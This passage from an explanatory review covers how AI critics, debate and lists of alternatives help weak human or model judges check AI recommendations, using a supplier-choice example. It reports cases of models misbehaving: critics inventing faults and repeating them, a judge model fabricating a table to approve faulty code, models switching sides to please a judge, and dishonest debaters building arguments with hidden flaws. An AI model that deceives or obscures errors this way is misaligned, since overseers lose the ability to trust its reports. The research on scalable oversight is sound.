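This study is limited in two ways as evidence about forgone value. First, all nine analyses were defensible, so none was a better option that the agent had passed over. Moving towards the median is sensible when no result is more trustworthy than the others, but it doesn't pick out the best option when some are better, as with three quotations for the same job. Second, the set came from human experts, through BLADE, a benchmark of analysis choices that experts had validated, and an AI agent ran the analyses. An assistant that writes its own list may leave out the most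 important alternative.

### Alternatives beside flawed work

A principal may also have to notice that the first answer is poor. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find shortcomings in eight AI-written analyses of a television company's sales data. Participants read a plain-language description of each analysis, along with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. The three best reviewers earned a bonus.

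No flaw was obvious to all ten participants, and each of them missed some of the serious ones. They flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements. In one task, the AI proposed new variables for predicting sales, and no participant noticed which useful ones it had left out. The manager faces a similar problem with Supplier B.

In a second survey, 18 people reviewed new analyses divided into clear steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternative methods. One analysis had a fairly obvious flaw: the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine participants caught this when they saw the steps alone, but only four of nine did when they also saw alternatives. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time. In the first survey, which used ordinary paragraphs, five of ten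 caught the flaw.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. Participants found more flaws without alternatives in three of the eight tasks, and clearly more with them in four. In those four tasks, most of the flaws they found were unrelated to the alternatives shown, so the lists may have encouraged closer reading without helping anyone compare methods. Only some participants recognised that an alternative was an improvement, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

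Commentary on a recommendation can have even less effect. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict incomes and reoffending with help from a statistical model. Some participants also read GPT-4's account of how each fact about a person supported the model's prediction. This did not significantly improve their accuracy, whether they saw the commentary all at once or piece by piece. Accuracy did improve when an algorithm chose which pieces to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted to them.

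### A lower threshold with the same accuracy

A display of alternatives can also change how readily people accept an answer without changing how often they are right. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells true cases from false ones. The decision criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. If H is the share of true cases the person accepts and F the share of false cases, then

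d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose one reviewer accepts 70% of true cases and 30% of false ones, while another accepts 84% and 48%. Both have a d′ of about 1.05, so they tell true from false equally well. But the first has a criterion of 0 and the second about −0.47, so the second says yes on weaker evidence.

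In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI's help came from GPT-4 outputs, which the researchers selected so that 70% were right. The table shows how each form of help moved the criterion compared with a fifth group that had no help.

| Help from the AI | Change in criterion |
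|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternative interpretations to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The recommendation shifted the criterion by about the same amount with alternative interpretations (−0.21) as without them (−0.19). For the first reviewer above, a shift of −0.21 would raise acceptance of true cases from 70% to 77% and of false cases from 30% to 38%. People with more relevant knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no more stable.

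Whether a lower criterion is worse depends on how serious each kind of error is, and the unaided group was already cautious, with an estimated criterion of 1.16. But a manager who wants to judge suppliers by a fixed standard has some reason to ask for the options before asking which one the assistant prefers. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

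### Lists that may contain the right diagnosis

Surfacing can be tested more cleanly in medicine, because researchers know the right diagnosis and can choose whether to list it. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) had 90 medical students diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses that was not written by AI. The list included the right diagnosis for half of the patients, and the researchers warned the students that the list might not include it.

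*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial in which 22 physicians read 16 case histories. Half of the physicians also saw an AI system's ten leading diagnoses. Each physician could list up to three diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as correct if it included the right one.

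| Trial and type of list | Correct without a list | Correct with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Kämmer and colleagues, right diagnosis listed | 49% | 75% |
| Kämmer and colleagues, right diagnosis missing | 49% | 43% |
| Harada and colleagues, right diagnosis listed | 72.7% | 84.1% |
| Harada and colleagues, right diagnosis missing | 38.6% | 30.7% |

Only the students' gain from 49% to 75% was statistically significant. If the other differences are real, the value of a list depends on how often it contains the right diagnosis. At these rates, a list would improve students' overall accuracy if it included the right diagnosis in more than about 19% of cases. For physicians, the threshold is about 41%. The physicians' list included it in exactly half of cases, which may be why their overall accuracy barely changed, at 57.4% with the list and 56.3% without.

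The students improved mainly because the list showed them diagnoses they had not thought of. A separate group received no list but had to write down every diagnosis they considered. The right one appeared in 69% of their notes, compared with 89% for students whose checklist contained it. Final accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 53% to 75%. The students could often recognise a diagnosis they had failed to recall, and could order up to 30 tests on each patient to check it.

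Their confidence was a poor guide to whether the list had helped. On a scale from 10 to 100, it averaged 59 without a list, 73 when the list contained the right diagnosis and 68 when it did not. Similarly, a manager with a list of five suppliers could feel more certain that it covers the market even though it omits Supplier B.

Inexperienced people may find it harder to reject a bad list. In the trial by Harada and colleagues, interns wrote down only wrong diagnoses from the AI's list in 25% of their answers, compared with 9.4% for senior physicians. The trend was significant only after adjustment for other factors. But the least experienced may also benefit most from a list. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased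 lists removed much of the benefit.

In a larger trial, clinicians helped by a language model listed the right diagnosis less often than the model did alone. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) had 20 clinicians work through 302 difficult published cases. The clinicians' top ten included the right diagnosis in 51.7% of cases with the model's help, 44.4% with search tools and 36.1% with neither. The model's own top ten included it in 59.1%. These figures measure surfacing, meaning whether the right diagnosis reached the list, and not whether anyone chose it.

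A single wrong recommendation may do more harm than an incomplete list. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Lists without the right diagnosis lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly, but a list doesn't push the reader towards one wrong answer.

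### Lists whose length reflects uncertainty

A system can also make the list longer when it is less sure. Conformal prediction does this with a statistical guarantee. The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 5%, and collects cases with known answers. For each case, the method computes a score for the right answer y to question x:

s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y

Here f(x)_y is the probability the model gave to y. The method then finds a threshold that about 95% of these scores fall below, and for a new question it lists every answer whose score is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the list includes every answer the model gives a probability above 10%. The list may have one answer when the model is confident and four when it is uncertain. On average, at least 95% of lists will include the right answer, provided new cases resemble the old ones.

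Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared these variable-length lists with fixed lists of three and with no help. They assigned 450 people to three tasks: naming objects in briefly shown photographs, labelling the emotion in online comments and classifying names in text. Compared with no help, the fixed lists improved accuracy by standardised effects of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, although the first was not significant. The variable lists did better than the fixed ones on all three tasks, by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, though both contained the right answer about equally often. The variable lists helped most when they contained only one answer, so part of the benefit came from selectively leaving alternatives out.

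When people compare the options on a list, they can often miss the right one. In the emotion task, the fixed list contained the right label 94% of the time, but participants chose it only 55.4% of the time. With variable lists, they chose correctly 59.1% of the time. Someone who always accepted the model's first choice would have scored 67.2%. The model alone also beat people with either kind of list on names in text. On photographs, people did better than the model even without help. The researchers did not show participants the model's ranking or probabilities, so participants could not see which answer it ranked first.

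*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no well-defined best way to use such a list. The guarantee covers the list as a whole and does not include the probability that each entry is right. The guarantee also requires past cases with known right answers. A purchasing department rarely has these, because it has no record of whether a supplier it never contacted would have been the best choice.

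### Language models as decision makers

A firm might ask a smaller, cheaper model to review the alternatives. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested how eight models respond to suggestions in a game that people had already played. The player chooses one of several baskets, each with hidden quantities of different prizes. The player knows how many points each prize is worth and loses two points for each quantity they reveal.

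In some rounds the game suggests a basket and reveals its largest quantity for free. The information is true, but it shows the basket at its most attractive. The game either picks a basket at random and suggests it before the player begins, or adds a new basket and suggests it after the player has chosen.

People took the early suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. Responses to late suggestions varied more. People accepted 34% of them and most models accepted more, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini accepted only 13% and 15%. Models also switched to late suggestions that were worse than the basket they had already chosen.

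The suggestions barely changed people's scores, which averaged 171.0 points without one and 172.1 with an early one. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o matched people at 171.4 points, but no model averaged more than 158.9 with an early one. The extra information, though true, therefore lowered GPT-4o's average by at least 12 points. Cherep and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step and showed them examples of human play, but neither removed their sensitivity to suggestions.

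All eight models are now old, and current ones may be harder to sway. Still, if a reviewer accepts most suggestions, the manager learns little when it accepts one. A firm could test its reviewer beforehand by offering it alternatives known to be worse and counting how often it switches to them.

### Preference and quality

These results suggest that a list is most useful when the principal knows something relevant that the assistant does not, most clearly their own preferences. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that a single recommendation can suit users poorly when their preferences differ, and that offering several lets each user pick the best fit. It also cites evidence that very long lists overload people and lead to worse decisions.

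A simple calculation shows when choosing from a list beats accepting the first recommendation. Suppose the values of n suppliers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the manager picks the one that looks best. If r is the correlation between the manager's impressions and the true values, the average gain over a supplier picked at random is

gain = r × σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, about 0.85 for three suppliers and 1.49 for nine. The same formula gives the gain from accepting the assistant's top choice, with the correlation between the assistant's ranking and the true values in place of r. On this model, the manager should choose from the list only if their own impressions are more accurate than the assistant's ranking.

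If σ is $20,000 a year and the assistant's correlation is 0.6, its first choice among three suppliers gains the firm about $10,200 a year. If the suppliers differ mainly in delivery times and the manager knows that the warehouse is nearly full, the manager's correlation might be 0.9, for a gain of about $15,200. If they differ in how well their cartons resist damp, which the manager cannot judge, a correlation of 0.3 would gain only about $5,100. Compared with taking the assistant's first choice, letting the manager choose from the list makes the firm about $5,000 better off in the first case and $5,000 worse off in the second. A manager who could combine their own impressions with the assistant's ranking would do better than either alone, but the participants in the emotion and name tasks had no ranking to combine with their impressions.

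The experiments only partly support the distinction between preference and quality. When the choice depended on preference, the students in the travel-planning study usually accepted a trade-off that suited the traveller and rejected one that did not. However, *Agentic Path Maps* did not test the benefit in its aquarium example, because its participants had no private knowledge about which analysis was right for them. When the choice depended on quality, the business users struggled to compare statistical methods, as the distinction predicts. But the list helped the medical students considerably, even though a diagnosis is a question of fact, because they knew enough medicine to recognise the answer and had tests to check it.

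The usefulness of a list therefore depends on whether the principal can tell the options apart, however they differ. No experiment seems to have given the same people lists of options they can tell apart and lists of options they can't, while keeping everything else the same. Until one does, the purchasing manager could use the list directly to compare delivery times and contract terms. To compare the cartons, the manager could order samples from each supplier and leave them in a damp room for a week.

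## A second model that challenges the choice

The assistant's list may leave out good options, so the purchasing manager can also give the recommendation to a second model. The manager can ask that model to be an advocate, which must argue for an assigned option whatever it would itself conclude, or a critic, which is free to agree or disagree with the first model's choice. The role matters a great deal because, even if both would write the same paragraph in favour of Supplier B, the advocate would have written one for any other supplier it was assigned.

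### An advocate for a rejected supplier

Suppose the assistant's list puts Supplier A first and rejects Supplier B, saying B cannot handle the volume. The manager gives a second model the specification and the price lists and tells it to make the best case for B. From the page of argument it returns, the manager picks out the claims that can be checked, such as B's price or the size of its largest current order, and phones B about them.

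The manager learns nothing from the existence of a page arguing for B, because the model would have written one for even the worst firm on the list. Any information has to come from the page's content, and mostly from the part the manager can check.

A case for another option can also be informative when it lacks substance. If a capable advocate searched hard and found only "a strong culture of partnership", the manager has a reason to stay with A.

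An advocate also needs an option to argue for. If Supplier B is not on the list, the manager can only ask the second model to argue for "some other supplier", and the result depends on whether the model finds B.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Human groups have long used the same device by appointing a member as devil's advocate to oppose the option the group prefers. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk likewise report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research favoured the technique over relying on experts without organised conflict.

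Sincere dissent seems to work better than a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a minority that sincerely held its view with three versions of the devil's advocate. Participants either knew that the advocate personally agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or did not know. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions participants produced, which is close to measuring whether better options surface. The sincere minority did better than all three versions. In an earlier experiment, the devil's advocate had mostly led people to think of more support for their original view.

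The likelihood ratio explains part of this result, because a sincere objection shows that someone considered the matter and reached a different conclusion. But an advocate known to share the assigned view gives much the same evidence, and also fell short. The role itself may put people off. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, suggests this is because people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

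A language model can also challenge the choice a human group is making. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that everyone shared and some that no one else had, so the group had to pool them to identify the best candidate. In two of the three conditions, a model followed the chat, summarised it, prompted quiet members and raised another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer. The right candidate won a unanimous vote in 15 of 46 groups without the model, compared with 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately and 26 of 46 when it wrote to the whole group.

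The experiment did not test the devil's advocate separately from the summaries and prompts, so how much it contributed to the gain is unknown. Group members also knew about all three candidates from the start, but each lacked information that others held. When the model wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 without the model. A similar challenge might lead a colleague in the warehouse to mention that Supplier B served a previous employer well, but it would not help if nobody in the firm had heard of Supplier B.

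Users don't always think having an AI challenge their decisions is worth the effort. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said that if the outcome is the same either way, deciding without the AI takes less energy.

### Models arguing for positions they do not hold

People appointed as devil's advocate can struggle to argue points they don't believe, and *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that their objections may then be superficial or less persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in language models.

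The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One asks whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. They put each question to four models several times, in different words, and dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording. They treated each model's stable answers to the remaining 145 questions as its beliefs. The models then debated in pairs before a less capable judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and argued both for and against their own positions.

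All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they held. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, without information about that model's beliefs, it tended to rate the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

Models may have won more often with their own position simply because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already agreed with it, rather than because they were sincere. In debates where both sides argued at the same time, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its decisions on average, whoever was debating. Some questions were lopsided, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, and the debaters and Haiku may have shared an opinion on those. The questions also have no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the winning side was better.

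Still, the ratings are a reason for caution when a manager asks a model to argue for Supplier B. A clear argument with plenty of evidence does not show that the model would choose B if the choice were left to it.

Carro and colleagues sometimes let a model choose which side to defend after describing a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own position. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor, but they rarely switched without the description. They were told to persuade, so a critic told to assess might behave differently. Still, a manager who mentions that the board already likes Supplier A gives the critic a reason to agree that has nothing to do with packaging.

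### A critic that may agree

To use a critic, the manager gives a second model the recommendation, the specification and the firm's criteria, and asks whether the firm should accept the recommendation. The critic answers yes or no and gives reasons, which the manager checks before deciding.

The critic's verdict can be evidence even when the manager cannot check its reasons. The fluent critic in the earlier example objected in 60% of the cases with a better option and in 30% of those without one. Its objection therefore raised the probability that a better option existed from 30% to 46%, while its agreement would lower that probability to about 20%.

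These figures depend on a critic that can agree with the recommendation. A critic told "Tell me what is wrong with this recommendation" will object nearly every time, which makes it an advocate against Supplier A. It is better to ask the critic whether the recommendation should stand, and to make clear that a false objection counts as a mistake.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for computer code, although the models sometimes invented problems. The most detailed recent test is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

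### An experiment with five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues paired a stronger model with a weaker judge in five combinations. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems, and two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and produce a new grid exactly. The stronger model first wrote an answer as the "proposer". The same model, in a separate role as critic, then agreed or disagreed with that answer. Proposer and critic argued over two rounds, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. According to its instructions, the critic would lose if it rejected an answer that the judge found correct.

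In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without an opponent. The proposer chose its own answer in both conditions, so consultancy was not weakened by making it defend an answer it would have rejected. The judge could see the full problem and answer throughout, so the critic had no hidden information to reveal.

Simple accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything, because most of the answers were right. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For each of the two labels, "right" and "wrong", the judge gets a score

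F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

where h is the number of answers that correctly received the label, f the number that received it by mistake and m the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

The table shows how much macro-F1 changed when a critic took part. The likelihood ratio, worked out here from the critics' error rates, compares how often the critic objected to wrong answers with how often it objected to right ones.

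| Task | Stronger model / judge | Change in macro-F1 over consultancy | Critic objected to wrong answers | Critic objected to right answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 73% | 4.7% | 15 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 78% | 1.3% | 58 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 49% | 2.8% | 18 |
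| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 47% | 4.4% | 11 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 63% | 16% | 4 |

The ratios for the puzzles are rough because Gemini's is based on one false objection and Opus's on two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better on its own and the gain fell to 7.3 points, a figure Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable.

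The three pairs that improved did so mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. As a share of all answers, these mistaken approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the larger Qwen pair, they fell from 16.0% to 8.7%. About a quarter of that pair's answers were wrong, so the judge went from approving about six in ten wrong answers to approving one in three. Right answers that the judge rejected changed by less than 3 percentage points in each pair, also as a share of all answers.

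Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, the judges in these three pairs reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not change measurably. For the Opus pair, the shorter version cost an estimated $0.76 per puzzle instead of $1.55. Rebuttals might still be useful for training models, but the experiment did not test this.

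The gain also did not come from having more text to read. In a preliminary test on code, the researchers added a second consultant instead of a critic, and this consultant defended its own answer. The larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one lost 5.6 points.

### When the judge can use a critique

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims instead of taking them on trust.

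The gpt-oss pair shows why the first condition compares two models. Its critic's objections were informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 11. But the judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected about 60% of wrong answers and 5.5% of right ones when it read the answer without a critic or defence, which is also a ratio of about 11. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's own rejections had a ratio of only about 6, compared with 15 for the critic's objections, so the critic could give the judge useful information.

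A critic no better than its judge was not useful in this experiment, although equally good reviewers can help each other if they make different mistakes. When the researchers replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with the pair's stronger model, the gain from a critic shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the new judge needed less help. This is encouraging for a weak principal, who has the most room to benefit.

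Checking was easier than solving in all five pairs. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly. This was true both of the pairs that gained from a critic and of those that didn't, so a strong model's advantage at checking does not predict where it will help as a critic.

For the second condition, the researchers examined how judges had reached their correct verdicts. In the three pairs that improved, judges did their own checks in 78% to 100% of the reviewed cases. Gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The critic seems to have led these two judges to do less work. Claude Opus classified the judges' behaviour and no human verified the classifications, so the large drops are more reliable than the exact percentages.

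In one programming problem, a program had to build a tree whose branches added up to a requested total. It accepted any total of at least n, the number of nodes, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples in the problem, added a trivial one and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge wrote a new test case and found the error.

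In the other problem, the critic correctly warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the program contained no such case. It then approved the program with 99% confidence.

Critics invent faults too, and more often where the judge cannot easily catch them. On the puzzles, 0.8% to 1.7% of critic verdicts were objections to right answers, compared with 3.0% to 10.7% on code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule for a puzzle is hard to defend against several worked examples, whereas a false account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge that isn't running it. One critic overlooked a step that lowers a counter and claimed that a correct program gave the wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the step, the critic repeated its claim.

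The two conditions are still a hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues warn that they tested only five pairs. The three that improved were also the most capable, and the other two met neither condition, so the experiment cannot show how much each condition matters. They suggest testing a critic and judge on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on that pair.

### Criticising an acceptable choice

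The critic in this experiment judged whether a given answer was right and did not offer one of its own. Each task also had a right answer. If the manager asked the same critic whether Supplier A meets the specification at the quoted price, it should correctly answer yes, and the firm would still forgo $40,000 a year.

A critic can find an error by examining the answer itself. For example, it can show that a program fails on one input without being able to write a program that works. But a critic that reads Supplier A's quotation won't learn from it that Supplier B exists. To object to an acceptable choice, the critic has to find an alternative, confirm that it is available and meets the specification, and show that it is better by the manager's criteria. This is the same search the first assistant faced, so the critic loses much of the advantage of checking an answer over producing one.

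It is easier for the critic to object without naming a better option. It might point out that the assistant searched only one directory, or that Supplier A charges far more than the cost of its cardboard would suggest. Either point could persuade the manager to keep looking and indicate where, even if the critic hasn't found Supplier B.

The first condition becomes harder to meet, because the critic must now be better than the manager at telling whether something better exists, which depends on how well it searches. Opus 4.6 missed half of the wrong answers in the experiment even though it was shown each one, and a critic that must also find the better option will presumably miss more. If it finds nothing, it will agree with the choice of Supplier A, but after a poor search that agreement is weak evidence that no better option exists.

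Claims may be easier to check in purchasing. The judges had to trace programs by hand, but a manager can confirm Supplier B's price and minimum order with a phone call. Claims about reliability or resistance to damp take longer to check, and the manager might be tempted to accept them without checking, as the weaker judges did.

Purchasing criteria are also looser than the tests for a program. In earlier experiments on another set of coding tasks, BigCodeBench, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate led judges to approve wrong answers 90% of the time, up from 30% when they saw the answer alone. They traced the problem to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and a later automated review flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks. A similar ambiguity arises if the assistant prefers Supplier A for its price and the critic prefers Supplier D for its faster delivery. Both could be right under different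 readings of what the firm wants. Their disagreement would show that the manager hasn't said how much a week's delay costs, and D might not be a better option.

The most troubling result for this use is that in 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic approved a wrong answer, it had accepted the proposer's framing, such as a proposed rule for a puzzle, and checked the answer against that instead of the original problem. A critic that starts from the assistant's shortlist could make the same mistake by confirming that Supplier A is the cheapest of the five names on it. The manager could instead withhold the shortlist and give the critic only the specification, the criteria and A's quotation. The critic would then have to return a quotation from any supplier it rates above A or, if it found none, a list of the directories it searched.

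## Debate between two options

A critic loses nothing by agreeing with the assistant's choice after a careless search. Debate gives a second model a reason to search harder, because it can win by naming a better option. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method for training models on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. One of their first examples is a choice between acceptable holiday destinations.

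### Alaska or Bali

Both models see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning. In this design, each debater chooses its own side, unlike an advocate, and the two may give the same answer.

In the example, Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one model resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have chosen Bali after Bob's first answer without remembering the passport, or Alaska after Alice's objection without knowing about the expedited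 service.

If the judge can correctly compare any two destinations, the two opening answers are enough in principle. Whenever Alice names a destination that isn't the best, Bob can win by naming a better one, so her only safe answer is the best destination. The judge only has to compare the two destinations they name. In the purchasing example, Alice recommends Supplier A, Bob finds Supplier B, and the manager compares them. The manager could not test the claim "No supplier is better than A" by questioning a single model, but in a debate Bob has an incentive to refute it.

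### How a short exchange can settle a long argument

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model supplies a solution to check, the judge can answer harder ones, and an opponent who attacks the solution extends the range again. A debate of two statements can settle any question of the form

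there is an x such that, for every y, H(x, y) = 1

In the manager's case, x is the supplier that Alice names, y is any rival that Bob could name, and H equals 1 if the manager still prefers Alice's supplier. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate in which both sides play optimally gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited.

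This is possible because the debaters argue about only one branch of a large argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers, but it works equally well on invoices. Suppose Alice claims that a firm paid a certain total for 1,024 orders and must also state a total for each half. If her overall figure is false and the halves add up to it, at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after ten rounds a single invoice is left. The manager has done some addition and read one invoice, but the result is evidence about all 1,024, because Bob would have steered towards any error he knew of.

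The theorem assumes that both models have unlimited computing power, so Bob never overlooks an error or a better supplier. In practice, Bob might overlook either. If Alice names Supplier A and Bob finds no error or better supplier, the manager has the same kind of evidence as from any other failed search, and its strength depends on how well Bob searched.

The judge must also be able to settle the last disputed step. The manager can settle a dispute about Supplier B's price, but not one about how well B's cartons resist damp. The options may also be too different to rank, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits this and can justify it. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. To rebut this, Bob would have to show that Bali has an advantage that isn't offset by any advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable.

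### When neither debater names the best option

After Bob counters Alice's suggestion of Alaska with Bali, Alice might think of somewhere better than either and reply, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Under the rules, Bob should still win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This keeps the debate to one line of argument and penalises Alice for a weak opening. Over many rounds of training, she should learn to start with Hawaii.

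If one of the debating models thinks of a third supplier halfway through, a manager with one contract to sign wants to hear about it, whichever model wins. The manager could hold a new debate between that supplier and the one that won, and repeat this until neither model has another supplier to suggest. This finds the best supplier that the models named, provided the manager compares each pair correctly.

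Debate does not reveal options that neither model names. For example, if a manager asks two models to recommend a supplier and both start with Supplier A, the manager sees them agree and no debate takes place. This is a particular risk when the debaters are copies of the same model, since both would then tend to overlook the same firms.

### Interested parties and verifiable facts

Economists studied a similar contest long before AI debate. In Crawford and Sobel's model, described earlier, an adviser can claim anything because the listener can't check it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) instead examines advisers who can withhold facts but can't misstate them, because the decision maker can verify whatever they disclose.

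When facts can be verified, a shrewd decision maker may need only one adviser, even a biased one. Suppose a supplier says nothing about its delivery time. A manager who knows the supplier could have documented it assumes the worst. Every supplier except the slowest therefore does better by disclosing its delivery time, so the manager can infer that a silent supplier is the slowest. This reasoning requires the manager to know which facts the supplier could have disclosed and what the supplier stands to gain, and a weak principal often knows neither.

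Competition can make up for a decision maker's lack of sophistication. If, for every wrong decision, at least one party prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it, those facts come out even when the decision maker takes the evidence at face value. Two advisers are not enough if their interests coincide. If both earn a commission on expensive suppliers, neither has a reason to mention a cheap one. Debate scores one model's win as the other's loss, which gives the two models opposed interests only over which of them wins. They can still share a reason to leave out a third supplier.

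Irving and colleagues tested how useful evidence is when debaters can select it but not falsify it. Two automated players saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. One player claimed the true digit, the other claimed a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels, while the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

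That figure depended on making the liar commit to a false digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer as pixels were revealed, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. The manager can apply this rule by having each model name its supplier and state its main claims, with quotations, before either sees the other's answer.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Many disputes can't be settled by a single piece of evidence. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

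Their simplest example uses a very large number whose prime factors nobody knows, though a quick mathematical test proves they exist. A dishonest debater claims that there are none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. One of these must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which could take more computing power than anyone has. Dividing the range again doesn't help, because nearly every piece the judge examines will contain no factor.

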